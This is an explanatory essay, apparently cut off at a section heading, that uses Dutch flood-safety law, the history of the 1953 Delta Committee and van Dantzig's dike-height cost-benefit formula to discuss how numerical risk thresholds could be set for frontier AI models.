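# Setting acceptable risk levels for frontier AI on the model of Dutch flood standards

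## What an explicit risk limit is

The Grebbedijk is a 5.5-kilometre river dike between Wageningen and Rhenen in the central Netherlands. It keeps the Nederrijn, a branch of the Rhine, out of the low-lying Gelderse Vallei. Dutch law limits the chance that the dike fails and the valley floods to 1 in 30,000 per year. The dike also has a stricter alert value of 1 in 100,000 per year. Once the estimated chance of flooding exceeds the alert value, preparations to reinforce the dike begin. Both figures appear in the *Projectbesluit dijkversterking Grebbedijk* (2025), the decision in which Waterschap Vallei en Veluwe, the public water board that manages the dike, committed to strengthening it. The dike had met neither standard in its statutory assessment of 2017.

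The numbers are strict because a breach would be very costly. Provincie Utrecht (2015) put the damage at €27 billion, allowing for the railways and motorways that link the east and west of the country. *Area development Grebbedijk*, an article in the construction trade publication GWW-bouw, says the water could reach Amersfoort. Missing the standard is not in itself an emergency, though. The dike already fell short of the older standards in 2014, and the water board's *Motivering en Overwegingen Ontwerp-Projectbesluit Grebbedijk* (2024) describes that shortfall as a signal to start preparing a solution, not as an urgent problem.

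The Grebbedijk is one of 237 dike segments, stretches of flood defence that each have their own legal standard. A similar standard for an advanced AI model would set the highest yearly probability of catastrophe that the country accepts from it. Whether legislators could write one depends partly on what that probability means and what someone would have to know to check it.

### Risk and yearly probability

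Risk managers use "risk" to mean the likelihood and severity of a harm together, while in everyday speech it often means only the likelihood. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), uses the risk managers' meaning. A risk threshold in this sense is a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. The Dutch standard is such a limit, set at 1 in 30,000 per year for a flood, which the law defines as one that causes deaths or substantial economic damage (Staatsblad, the official law gazette, 2016).

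Neither a severity definition nor a probability is much use alone. A severity definition, such as "an incident that kills more than 1,000 people", contains no probability, so a company or regulator cannot use it to decide how much risk is too much. A probability alone leaves out how much harm a failure would do. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, compares a system that has a 1 in 100 chance per year of failing and killing one person with a system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of failing and killing a hundred. Both average 0.01 deaths per year, but many people would object more to the second.

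Dutch law accepts a higher chance of flooding where a flood would do less harm. IPLO's *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2024), a government office's edition of the decree, lists the limit for each segment of the flood defences. The segment listed after the Grebbedijk has a limit of 1 in 100 per year, and the strictest limit in the table is 1 in 1,000,000 per year.

People often turn a figure such as 1 in 10,000 per year, which goes back to a Dutch committee's work after the flood of 1953, into "once in 10,000 years". Engineers call those 10,000 years the return period. The phrase misleads because it suggests that floods come at regular intervals, or that nobody alive today need think about one. If the yearly probability is p, and one year's outcome has no effect on the next, the chance of at least one flood in n years is

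1 − (1 − p)^n

If the yearly chance of a flood, p, is 1/10,000, the chance of at least one flood in a 70-year life is 1 − 0.9999^70, or about 0.7%. Over 10,000 years, the chance of at least one flood is 63%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. The same formula gives the following values for a dike that stays exactly at its legal limit for a lifetime.

| Legal limit per year | Chance of at least one flood in 70 years |
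|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 51% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 30,000 (Grebbedijk) | 0.23% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.007% |

About fifty segments have the limit in the top row.

The water board makes a version of the mistake in its own decision, which explains the Grebbedijk's limit as a duty to hold back a water level that occurs on average once in 30,000 years. Apart from the return period, this confuses two quantities. The exceedance probability is the chance that the river rises above a given level, while the flood probability is the chance that the dike fails, which can happen with the water well below the crest. In the board's analysis of the Grebbedijk, only about 320 metres of the dike fall short on the failure mechanism that depends on height, in which waves wash over the crest and erode the grass. Along roughly four kilometres, the inner slope may slide under groundwater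 pressure, and in places seeping water can carry sand away from beneath the dike.

Besides a time period, a limit must specify what it applies to. The Dutch limits apply to each dike segment, so the chance of a flood somewhere in the country is higher than the chance for any one segment. If a hundred independent dikes each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing per year, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is almost 1%. An AI limit could similarly apply to each model, each company, or all models in use together, and a per-model limit that seems strict may still allow a high total risk across the industry.

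### Other limits, and other ways of judging safety

Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of failures "which would prevent continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Much of the difference between this figure and the higher Dutch limits arises because the Dutch limits are per year. An aircraft that flew 3,000 hours in a year at exactly the aviation limit would have a yearly probability of 3 in a million, which lies between the Grebbedijk's limit and the strictest Dutch one.

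The UK nuclear industry has two limits for the risk of death to a member of the public, per plant per year. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". For comparison, the TU Delft chapter puts a young man's yearly chance of dying in traffic at about 1 in 10,000, and the yearly chance of dying because a structure fails at about 1 in 10 million.

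Between two such bounds, many industries require the operator to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The test comes from the UK's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. An operator typically passes it by showing that the cost of any further safety measure would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. ALARP contains no number. How safe a plant must be depends on what the next improvement costs, so two plants can both comply at different levels of risk. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of four industries by Behrens and Özcan, reports that the UK nuclear regulator judges each facility individually on the basis of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the facility is safe enough. Numbers matter less there than in the United States, where operators must show that the frequency of damage to a reactor's core stays below 1 in 10,000 per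 reactor per year. ALARP keeps operators under pressure to improve even after a plant has met its outer limit. Critics find it vague, and some blame it for excessive caution.

Regulators can also require the best available technology. This requirement does not limit the risk itself, so an operator can comply and still impose a large risk if the best technology is poor. Another possible criterion is consent, which makes a risk acceptable if the people who bear it have agreed to it. Consent works for mountain climbers, who accept a yearly chance of death of about 1 in 100, according to the TU Delft figures. It works badly for the residents of a valley, who cannot each choose the strength of the dike. It would also work badly for AI, because the victims of an attack planned using a model may never have used the model themselves.

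Unlike the technology test, a risk threshold sets the result the operator must achieve and, in its simplest form, lets the operator choose how to achieve it. Somebody then has to estimate the risk well enough to tell whether it is above or below the threshold.

### Frontier AI and its thresholds

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable existing models. The models that meet this definition change as AI improves. Koessler and colleagues gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples in 2024, and newer systems have since overtaken all three. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop frontier models, and much of the risk depends on a few decisions those companies make, such as whether to start a large training run or release a finished model.

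Discussion of catastrophic harm from these models centres on three possibilities. A model might help terrorists acquire a biological weapon or another weapon of mass destruction. It might help criminals or states carry out cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure. People might also lose control of an AI system, which could then cause large-scale harm on its own. The evidence for each differs in kind, since cybercrime has a long record and loss of control does not.

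Three sorts of threshold are in use or under discussion for such models:

- A risk threshold limits the likelihood of a harm of stated severity, for example by capping how much a model may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage.
- A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers required safeguards, such as the ability to give instructions for acquiring a biological weapon.
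- A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, such as the 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act, above which a model receives extra scrutiny.

Compute is the easiest to measure but the weakest indicator of risk. Capability is a better indicator, but the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how able they are, and how well society has prepared. The crest height of a dike is a similarly incomplete measure. It is easy to survey and it matters, but the Grebbedijk fails its standard even though most of it is high enough. Koessler and colleagues therefore regard risk thresholds as the best of the three in principle. However, they considered estimates of AI risk in 2024 too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They recommended that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability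 thresholds.

People disagree about whether figures from older industries can guide AI at all. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* summarises a discussion that the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute held with AI developers and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. Some participants pointed out that the risks of frontier models are hard to estimate because the models are new, change constantly, have little accident history and can serve almost any purpose. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its thresholds were first discussed. That reply has some force against the argument from novelty, but less against the argument from general purpose, because a reactor does one job in one place.

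### Why the Dutch case is instructive

Dutch flood law is a rare example of a democracy that put numbers on a catastrophe, in public, for a whole population. In Staatscourant's *Advies Raad van State* (2025) the responsible minister describes a system of about 3,500 kilometres of dikes, dams and dunes, all of which must meet their standards by 2050. The Delta Programme, the government's long-term plan for flood protection, adds a floor for individuals: by the same year, nobody behind the dikes should face a yearly chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood. (The Grebbedijk's alert value happens to be the same figure, but it concerns the failure of a dike and not the death of a person.)

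Behrens and Özcan found that governments also commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. AI, by contrast, relied mainly on companies governing themselves. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds but consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define them. Setting a numerical limit is a value judgement about how much harm to tolerate and at what cost, and participants in the OECD discussion warned that expressing the limit as a precise probability can hide this.

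In the Netherlands the judgement can be revised, and the government must lay any changes to the table before both chambers of parliament. An amendment drafted to take effect on 1 January 2026 removed a segment at Kessel, in the province of Limburg, after residents and local authorities unanimously asked for it. A flood there was unlikely to kill anyone, the expected damage did not justify the cost of strengthening the dike, and the works would have affected the surroundings too much.

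Floods are a natural hazard, whereas AI models are products that companies choose whether to build and release. The Dutch government can only decide how well to defend the land against the Rhine and the North Sea.

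## How the Netherlands came to write flood probabilities into law

For most of Dutch history nobody calculated how high a dike ought to be. After a flood, the people responsible closed the breaches and rebuilt the dike a little above the level the water had reached, which guarded only against floods like those that had already happened. Many of them saw floods as acts of God. *How High is High Enough?*, by the historians Kruizinga and Lewis (2018), adds that even after 1800 a shortage of money, gaps in the water-level records and the division of the dikes among many small authorities prevented systematic study of the question. The Delta Committee (Deltacommissie), which the government appointed in 1953, counted more than a hundred storm-flood disasters since about 1200, an average of 16 per century.

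### Lorentz, Wemelsfelder and the first design probability

In January 1916 a storm broke dikes around the Zuiderzee, an inlet of the North Sea that reached into the middle of the country. Bos and Zwaneveld put the number of victims at 51 in *Cost-benefit analysis for flood risk management and water governance in the Netherlands* (2017). Two years after the storm, parliament approved an old plan to close the inlet with a dam, the Afsluitdijk, partly for safety and partly to gain farmland. Critics feared the dam would raise storm tides along the coasts outside it, and in July 1918 the government asked a committee under the physicist Hendrik Lorentz to find out whether it would.

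Lorentz worked on the problem for eight years. He calculated the dam's effect first on the ordinary tide and then, separately, on storm surges, and he tested the theory against measurements from the Zuiderzee and similar waters abroad, such as the Bristol Channel. His committee specified where Friesland's dikes had to be raised and by how much. For the Afsluitdijk it recommended an extra metre, bringing the crest to between 7.5 and 7.8 metres above NAP, the Dutch reference level, which is close to mean sea level. The physics was new, but the calculation still used a storm from the record, adjusted for the dam. Parliament accepted the recommendations with little discussion. Kruizinga and Lewis regard this as the start of a Dutch habit of politicians accepting a dike height from experts as scientific fact.

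In 1939, Pieter Wemelsfelder, an engineer at the national public works agency Rijkswaterstaat, showed how to estimate the frequency of water levels higher than any on record. He took the high waters measured at one place over many years, counted how often the sea had reached or passed each level, and plotted those frequencies on a logarithmic scale. For Hook of Holland, where the Rotterdam waterway meets the sea, the points for 1888 to 1937 lay close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a frequency for levels that have never been measured. Because the line has no upper end, the method sets no highest possible flood and treats higher floods as increasingly rare. Wemelsfelder concluded that the sea had a reasonable chance of passing the highest recorded level within a century, and it did so in 1953.

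The government applied this thinking almost at once. In April 1939 it appointed a Storm Flood Committee, which dropped the old rule and looked for the level that the sea would have about a 20% chance of reaching in a century, or roughly 1 in 500 per year. For Hook of Holland in the year 2000, this level was 4.00 to 4.05 metres above NAP, well over the record of 3.28 metres from 1894. Engineers used the committee's levels for new dikes in North Brabant from 1940, so they were already designing some dikes to a stated probability before the 1953 flood, which is usually credited with prompting the idea. Plans for the rest of the southwest stalled. Bos and Zwaneveld attribute this to the plans' scale, the war and post-war governments' priority on rebuilding the economy.

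### The flood of 1953 and the choice of 5 metres

On the night of 31 January 1953 a severe storm coincided with a spring tide, and the water at Hook of Holland rose to 3.85 metres, 15 centimetres below the level that the Storm Flood Committee had told engineers to expect. The flood killed 1,836 people and forced more than 72,000 from their homes. It breached dikes in about 500 places, damaged nearly half of the 1,000 kilometres of dikes in the southwest and covered 129,000 hectares.

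The flood could have been much worse. The dike that protects the lowest and most crowded part of the country, around Rotterdam, also gave way, but a skipper plugged the gap with his ship. Bos and Zwaneveld estimate that about 3 million people lived in the area he saved.

Jacob Algera, the minister responsible for water, appointed the Delta Committee on 18 February. Its chairman was August Maris, the head of Rijkswaterstaat, and nearly all its members were engineers. Algera asked them to choose between raising more than a thousand kilometres of dikes by a metre or more and damming the sea inlets to shorten the coast. Within a year they had settled on the dams, but deciding how high to build was harder.

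The committee's minutes mention a figure of 5 metres above NAP as early as April 1953, but Kruizinga and Lewis found no scientific basis for it there. In a note of 22 June, *Voorlopige bepaling der Maatgevende SV-hoogten voor Hoek van Holland en Vlissingen*, the committee's secretary, Johan van Veen (1953), added a storm surge of 3.50 metres to a high spring tide of 1.25 metres and got 4.75 metres. The Deltacommissie's final report, which Maris handed over in December 1960, gives a fuller version of this reasoning. In 1953 a surge of 3.04 metres had come on top of a tide of 0.81 metres. But the surge had peaked at 3.25 metres a few hours before high water, and the highest tide of that storm season was 1.25 metres. If the peak had coincided with that tide, the same storm could have brought the sea to about 4.5 metres. A different track or a longer storm would have added more. The committee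 therefore took 5 metres as its first starting point, though this reasoning did not show how probable such a level was.

For that, the committee turned in the summer of 1953 to the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam, as van Dantzig and Hemelrijk (1958), in *Extrapolatie van de frequentielijn der hoge waterstanden te Hoek van Holland*, recall. David van Dantzig, who led the work, had little to go on. The measurements went back about seventy years and had many gaps. By filling in the earliest years from neighbouring stations, the committee eventually assembled a century of storm levels for Hook of Holland:

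| Level above NAP | Times the sea exceeded it, 1859–1958 |
|---|---|
| 2.91 m | 7 |
| 2.97 m | 4 |
| 3.00 m | 2 |
| 3.28 m | 1 |
| 3.85 m | 0 |

The sea passed 2.91 metres seven times in a hundred winters, which is enough for a fair estimate of the chance, about 1 in 14 per winter. It passed 3.5 metres only once in the century, and the Deltacommissie pointed out that the true chance could just as well be 1 in 200 or 1 in 50 per winter. The probability of exactly one such flood in a century is about 30% if the chance is 1 in 200 and 27% if it is 1 in 50, so a century of records can hardly distinguish the two. There is even less evidence for 5 metres, which is more than a metre above anything in the table.

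The committee admitted in its final report that many lines would fit the observations. After talks with the Mathematical Centre and Rijkswaterstaat, it adopted one of them as a "working line", which gave the sea a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding 5 metres in any year. Wemelsfelder's preliminary estimate of the level with that probability was 5.2 metres, and further work at the Mathematical Centre also put it somewhat above 5 metres. The Centre finally called 5 metres "on the low side" but "not entirely unacceptable" as a statistical estimate.

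### The mathematicians' optimum

The Centre's computer had produced a range of storm frequencies rather than the single set the committee had hoped for, and some members concluded that statistics alone could not determine the height. In March 1954 the economist Jan Tinbergen, later a Nobel laureate, joined the committee. He and van Dantzig argued that no dike is perfectly safe, so the right height is the one that minimises the sum of the building cost and the expected flood damage.

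Van Dantzig and his former student Koos Kriens tried this out on Terschelling, a thinly populated island far from the disaster area. Even there they had to guess future interest rates, the value of farmland after a salt-water flood and a price for human lives. They concluded that richer land should have stronger dikes. For the Randstad, the urban west that includes Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague, they calculated that the defences should withstand any storm with a probability above 1 in 125,000 per year, which meant a water level of 6 to 6.5 metres.

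Several engineers objected. Pierre de Blocq van Kuffeler, who had directed the Zuiderzee works, asked who could know the interest rate of the guilder in 125,000 years. This objection was weak because it treated a yearly probability as a forecast over the whole return period. His other objection was stronger. The model counted every storm that reached the top of the dike as a total catastrophe, but a real dike may survive a short overtopping undamaged, in which case a lower dike would provide the same safety. Other members disliked how the mathematicians had priced lives and the shock of a disaster. Some found it unethical to link safety to wealth, because they believed a villager was entitled to the same protection as someone in Rotterdam.

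These members wanted to return to extrapolating from past water levels. But that method also had unknowns, and van Veen was already citing long-term climate change as one. By 1954 the committee was stuck. Maris thought neither method could determine the height and proposed telling the government so. De Blocq van Kuffeler agreed that the choice was "a subjective one", which the people affected should make once they were properly informed.

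But he also thought that a report without a clear recommendation might cause the whole plan to fail. Maris worried that memories of the flood would fade and that taxpayers would grow less willing to spend 1.5 to 2 billion guilders. A contentious report might lead parliament to reject the works or build only some of them, leaving weak spots in the flood defences. According to Kruizinga and Lewis, the members therefore agreed to keep their dispute over methods out of the report and to sign it unanimously. They also left out the figure of 1 in 125,000 because they feared people would take it as a promise of safety for 125,000 years.

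In its interim report of February 1954, the committee conceded that it had been unable to calculate the risk of higher water levels. It recommended defences "about 1.5 to 2 metres" above the 1953 level, but some members found this too vague to persuade anyone. The next full treatment, in October 1955, was firmer. It concluded that the chance of a storm raising the water above 5 metres was probably below 1% per century, or 1 in 10,000 per year, and that this was an acceptable level of security.

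### Two accounts of 1 in 10,000

Sources disagree about whether this figure came from a calculation, which matters to anyone who wants to imitate the Dutch standard. The official handbook, the Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2017), states that the Delta Committee calculated an appropriate flood probability of 1 in 125,000 per year for central Holland and "eventually translated" it into a water level with an exceedance probability of 1 in 10,000. Kruizinga and Lewis argue instead that the committee chose a height the country would pay for and used the science to make it defensible.

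The handbook's account is based on engineering. A dike that must safely hold back a certain water level needs reserve strength, so that it does not collapse if the water rises a centimetre higher. The network estimates that dikes built for the 1-in-10,000 level had a flood probability below that figure, possibly around 1 in 100,000. If that is correct, the two numbers express nearly the same standard, one as the probability of a water level and the other as the probability of a flood. This is close to de Blocq van Kuffeler's better objection. But the handbook covers the conversion in one sentence of a text box, and cites no document from the 1950s in which the committee made it.

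Kruizinga and Lewis worked from the committee's minutes, letters and memoranda in the National Archives. These are good evidence for the order of events and for what the members decided to leave out, but weaker evidence for why they chose 5 metres. The most informative document is a letter of April 1954 in which de Blocq van Kuffeler argued that a standard of 7.5 metres, even if science and economics supported it, would mean no Delta Works at all, because the Dutch people were not convinced they needed it. The letter explains why the committee did not go much higher than 5 metres, but not why it chose 5 metres over 5.5. Kruizinga and Lewis write only that cost "appears" to have mattered more than science. They also interviewed Pieter Huisman, a former Rijkswaterstaat engineer who was not on the committee but knew several of its members. He recalled that some members had wanted 4.85 metres,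 which is the 1953 level plus the customary metre.

The committee's final report supports the historians on the order of events. The committee chose 5 metres first, then used the working line to give it a probability. The economic calculations began only in 1954, a year after 5 metres had appeared in the minutes. The mathematicians also did not think that the figure had been derived from their optimum. In a minority report, they insisted on 6 to 6.5 metres and called the remaining risk of a catastrophe in the Randstad "by no means negligible". They compared it with the government's campaign against polio, which spent considerably more per life it might save.

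Other summaries go further than the handbook. Bos and Zwaneveld write that the government introduced the norm after van Dantzig and Kriens had published their study, and Jorissen, Kraaij and Tromp, in *Dutch flood protection policy and measures based on risk assessment*, present 1 in 10,000 as the result of the cost-benefit analysis. The first claim does not fit the dates, since the committee printed the figure in 1955 and the study came out around 1960. It seems most likely that the engineers picked a plausible and affordable height, that the statisticians attached a rough probability to it, and that the dikes' reserve strength brought the result closer to the economic optimum than anyone could show at the time. Kruizinga and Lewis call the 5 metres "almost as arbitrary" as the old rule of thumb. That is too harsh if the final report's reasoning about tides and surges was part of the decision,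 but the surviving minutes do not settle whether it was.

### An act without a number

Parliament debated the Delta bill from 29 to 31 October 1957 on the basis of the interim reports. It did not have the minority report, which appeared later, with the final report. Algera told the members that the committee had found the economically optimal level of security, and Jaap Burger of the Labour Party said that science had spoken. Members barely discussed the level of risk. The only pointed question came from Henk Gortzak, a Communist, who asked why the state should aim for an "optimum" instead of spending more and removing the danger. Algera answered that nobody could remove it, and that a storm that came once every 10,000 years was a risk "one should be willing to take".

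The act of 8 May 1958, Staatsblad's *Deltawet* (1958), lists works and sets no numerical safety standard. Article 1 names the dams, from Walcheren to Noord-Beveland and on to Schouwen, Goeree-Overflakkee and Voorne, and the stretches of coast and waterway where existing defences must be strengthened. Article 2 leaves the plans to the Crown and the minister, after consultation with the provinces or with those who must carry out the work. The other articles deal with costs, expropriation and compensation for fishermen. In 1991 parliament extended the act through Staatsblad's *Wet van 31 oktober 1991 tot wijziging van de Deltawet* (1991), which added a barrier in the Nieuwe Waterweg near Rotterdam to the list.

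The 1 in 10,000 figure guided the country's largest public works for almost four decades without being law, so ministers could have built higher or lower without asking parliament to amend the act. The committee derived less strict figures for the other coastal areas by comparing potential flood damage there with that in central Holland. According to Bos and Zwaneveld, it ignored differences in dike costs.

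### From the rivers to the statute book

The Delta Committee had dealt only with the coast. Later committees set standards for the rivers, and the one that lasted, 1 in 1,250 per year for most of the Rhine and Meuse, came from an advisory committee in 1993. Its members gave much weight to the damage dike works had done to the river landscape. They also reasoned that a river flood, unlike a storm surge, usually gives enough warning to evacuate. They considered only 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,250, so nobody tested whether a stricter standard would have been worth the money.

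The rivers then rose in 1993 and again in 1995. At Lobith, where the Rhine enters the country, the flow peaked at 11,000 cubic metres per second the first time and 12,000 the second, against a record of 12,850 in 1926. The dikes held, but in 1995 nobody could guarantee that they would, and 250,000 people left their homes. The government started an urgent programme to reinforce the dikes and later a second one, Room for the River, which widened the rivers' path so that the country would not have to keep raising the dikes.

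The standards became law a year after the evacuation. The Flood Defences Act, published in Staatsblad (1996), applied to "dike-ring areas", which are areas enclosed by a ring of dikes, dunes and high ground. It gave each area its own exceedance probability, from 1 in 250 per year along the upper Meuse to 1 in 10,000 in central Holland. The high water may have hastened the bill's passage but did not inspire it, since the papers of the lower house, the Tweede Kamer (1989), contain a version from the 1988–1989 session with nearly the same definitions.

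The Water Act took over these standards in 2009, although a second Delta Committee had already declared them out of date. The government had given the committee one year to draw up a long-term plan for a changing climate, and in 2008 the committee advised making every standard ten times stricter. The advice seemed reasonable because the economy had grown fivefold since the 1950s and the sea was rising, but Bos and Zwaneveld note that the committee had not investigated it further. A cost-benefit study of all the main dike rings, already under way, found in 2011 that a tenfold increase everywhere would be inefficient and that only three regions needed much better protection. The government accepted the study's results in 2014 instead of simply adopting an expert committee's figure, as it had before. By one estimate that Bos and Zwaneveld cite, this avoided €7.8 billion of investment.

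The second committee influenced the kind of standard more than the numbers. *Analysing and evaluating flood risk governance in the Netherlands* (Kaufmann, van Doorn-Hoekveld et al., 2015) traces an approach based on risk, meaning the probability and consequences of a flood together, from the committee's report to the National Water Plan of 2009. In September 2014 the Delta Commissioner, the official in charge of the Delta Programme, advised the government to base new standards on this approach. Parliament turned this advice, the Delta Decision on flood risk management, into law by amending the Water Act (Staatsblad, *Wet van 2 november 2016 tot wijziging van de Waterwet*, 2016), with effect from 1 January 2017. The amendment's preamble starts from a minimum level of protection for every individual, and the cost-benefit results led to stricter standards where more was at stake.

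### What changed in 2017

Until 2017 the law set exceedance probabilities, which applied to water levels and not to the strength of the dikes. For a standard of 1 in 1,250 per year, engineers looked up the water level with that probability of being exceeded, and the dike had to hold it back safely. Technical guidelines determined how strong the dike had to be to do so, and many of them treated the first signs of damage, such as a broken revetment, as failure.

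The amended act limits the flood probability instead. To estimate it, engineers take each level the water might reach, multiply the probability of that level by the probability that the dike fails at it, and add up the results:

P(flood) = Σ P(water reaches level h) × P(dike fails at level h)

The two measures can differ widely. Suppose two dikes both have a design level that the river exceeds with a probability of 1 in 1,250 per year, so they would have the same number under the old standard. The first dike never fails below that level and fails one time in ten above it, so its flood probability is 1 in 12,500 per year. The second always fails above the design level. It also stands on sandy soil, and when the river reaches a lower height, which happens one year in ten, there is a 1% chance that water seeping underneath makes the dike fail. Its flood probability is about 1 in 560 per year.

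The act does not specify how much economic damage is "substantial" enough for an event to count as a flood. According to the Expertise Network for Flood Protection, engineers in practice assume that no flood has occurred if the average water depth in each postcode area stays below 20 centimetres.

The standards also now apply to individual dike segments instead of whole dike rings. The Gelderse Vallei used to have one standard for its ring, made up of the Grebbedijk in the south, dikes along the lakes in the north and high ground on either side. The Grebbedijk and the lake dikes now have separate standards, because a breach in one would do different damage from a breach in the other.

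The plans for reinforcement suggest that the new standards are tougher overall. Jorissen and colleagues report that 748 kilometres of dike had failed the last test against the old standards, and expected the total to reach roughly 1,900 kilometres under the new ones. Some of the new numbers nevertheless look weaker. Central Holland went from 1 in 10,000 to legal limits between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 30,000, depending on the segment. The network warns that the two sets of numbers are hard to compare. It believes the new requirements are stricter in practice almost everywhere, mainly because the old standards did not explicitly account for the length effect, which means that a longer dike is more likely to have a weak spot somewhere. That is hard to reconcile with the network's own estimate that the old dikes of central Holland had a flood probability of perhaps 1 in 100,000, well within the new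 limits.

The network treats a flood probability as a degree of belief, a measure of how likely a flood is given what engineers know. Poor knowledge of the soil under a dike therefore raises its flood probability, and drilling a few more boreholes can lower it without any change to the dike itself. In the 1950s the Delta Committee kept its doubts separate from the number it gave to parliament, but since 2017 engineers have had to include their uncertainty in the flood probability.

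### From act to decree

The limits' place in the law changed again on 1 January 2024, when the Environment and Planning Act, which merges most Dutch law on land, building and water, replaced this part of the Water Act. They are now in article 2.0c and part A of annex II of the Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving, a government decree under the new act (Helpdesk Water, 2022). The values still match those of 2017, according to the government gazette (Staatscourant, 2022).

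The government can therefore now change a limit by decree, whereas the Water Act required an act of parliament. It has begun to do so. The 2025 amendment that removed the segment at Kessel (Staatscourant, 2025) also tightened one of the figures for segment 210 from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,500 per year and added a new segment, 228, with values of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000.

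## Deriving a flood probability from costs and benefits

The Delta Committee declined to recommend van Dantzig's 6 metres, but later Dutch standards developed from his method of weighing building costs against expected flood damage. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956) sets out the method as a short calculation.

### The trade-off in one formula

Van Dantzig simplified the problem heavily by assuming that the sea does no damage until it rises above a critical level, which may be lower than the dike's crest, and then destroys everything behind the dike. Five quantities then determine the optimal flood probability.

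| Symbol | Meaning | Value for central Holland |
|---|---|---|
| p₀ | Yearly probability that the sea exceeds the existing dike's critical level | 0.0038 (for a level of 4.25 m above NAP) |
| α | Rate at which this probability falls with height | 2.6 per metre |
| k | Cost of raising the dikes by one more metre | 42 million guilders |
| V | Loss if the area floods | 20 billion guilders |
| δ | Yearly discount rate | 4% |

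Suppose engineers raise the dike by X metres. Every extra metre divides the exceedance probability by the same factor (about 13 when α is 2.6), so the new probability is

P = p₀ e^(−αX)

The expected loss is now PV per year. A fund of PV/δ, invested at the interest rate δ, would cover that loss every year for ever, and van Dantzig used this sum as the present cost of all future floods. Building costs a fixed amount I₀ plus k for each metre. The total is

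I₀ + kX + p₀ e^(−αX) V/δ

A higher dike increases the second term and shrinks the third. The total is smallest where one more centimetre costs exactly as much as it saves, so its derivative with respect to X must be zero:

k − α p₀ e^(−αX) V/δ = 0

Since p₀ e^(−αX) is the new probability P, the optimal probability is

P* = kδ/(αV)

The term kδ is a year's interest on the cost of another metre of height, and αPV is the rate at which extra height reduces the expected yearly loss. Building should stop when the two are equal.

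P* does not depend on the dike's starting height, because that height enters the calculation only through p₀, and p₀ appears only as part of the new probability. A low dike therefore needs a larger X than a high one, but both should end up at the same P*. P* does not depend on the fixed cost I₀ either, because I₀ is the same however high the dike is raised. Both results assume that each metre costs the same. Later Dutch models let the cost per metre rise with the height of the dike.

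### Van Dantzig's own numbers

With the values in the table, the formula gives an annual flood probability of 42 million × 0.04 / (2.6 × 20 billion) = 0.000032, or about 1 in 31,000. Lowering the probability from 0.0038 to this level requires raising the dikes by 1.83 metres, to 6.08 metres above NAP. That is close to the 6.00 metres van Dantzig thought sufficiently safe.

Doubling V halves the optimal probability to 1 in 62,000, and doubling δ to 8% doubles it to 1 in 15,500. The height changes little in either case, since halving the probability takes another 27 centimetres of dike, which would have cost about 11 million guilders. People can thus disagree widely about the right probability and still want dikes of similar height. Van Dantzig and Kriens recommended 6 metres again in 1960 and put the probability of exceeding that level at 1 in 125,000, whereas the 1956 values imply 1 in 24,900.

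Van Dantzig reached the 20 billion guilders by doubling his estimate of the material loss. The doubling allowed for deaths, cultural treasures and the shock of a disaster, after he had failed to find a defensible price for a life. According to Bos and Zwaneveld, he and Kriens considered the income that victims would have earned minus what they would have consumed, but the result was negative for elderly people and nearly all women. Government spending on safety did not yield a usable figure either, because the amount per life saved varied so much between programmes. The insured value of a senior civil servant on an aeroplane, about €45,000 in today's currency, would have justified only 3 more centimetres of dike after the 1953 flood. Doubling the material damage of that flood implies about €450,000 per death.

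Van Dantzig called the factor more or less arbitrary and wanted it set "by the responsible authorities rather than by scientists". Choosing no factor would still have put a value on deaths, because leaving them out of V values them at zero. The formula cannot determine what that value should be, but P* depends on it because P* changes in proportion to V.

### Estimating α from storm records

The value of α comes from the slope of Wemelsfelder's straight line. A steeper line means that higher water levels become rarer more quickly, so α is larger. Van Dantzig expressed the slope as the rise in water level that halves the frequency. Data on all high tides since 1888, the first year with reliable records, gave a rise of 21 centimetres, which makes α about 3.3 per metre.

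However, the highest floods consistently lay to the right of the line, as if they came from a different type of storm. The meteorologist C. J. van der Ham therefore picked out storms that had followed similar tracks, and statisticians at the Mathematical Centre fitted a new line to these alone. The halving height rose to 25 centimetres, and α fell to 2.8. Van Dantzig used 2.6 to be safe. He also tried a lognormal distribution, which fitted badly, and a Gumbel distribution, fitted only to the highest level of each year, which was no improvement.

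A probability of 1 in 10,000 is far beyond the range of such data. In 1954 the reliable record covered about 65 years, so the rarest level it could show directly had a frequency of around 1 in 65. Getting from there to 1 in 10,000 takes a little over seven more halvings, which means 1.5 metres of extra water if each halving takes 21 centimetres, or 1.8 metres if it takes 25. If engineers built for the extra 1.5 metres and 25 centimetres was the correct figure, the true probability would be about 1 in 4,500. Van Dantzig conceded that "there are no grounds to assume that this extrapolation will hold". Friction should make extremely high levels rarer than the extrapolation implies, but the records contained no sign of this effect.

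Uncertainty about α affects the target probability much less than the required dike height. Lowering α from 3.3 to 2.8 raises the optimal probability by less than a fifth, but adds about a quarter of a metre to the height needed to reach a given probability. Poor storm records therefore hinder checking whether a dike meets a standard more than they hinder choosing the standard.

### Growth and the sawtooth

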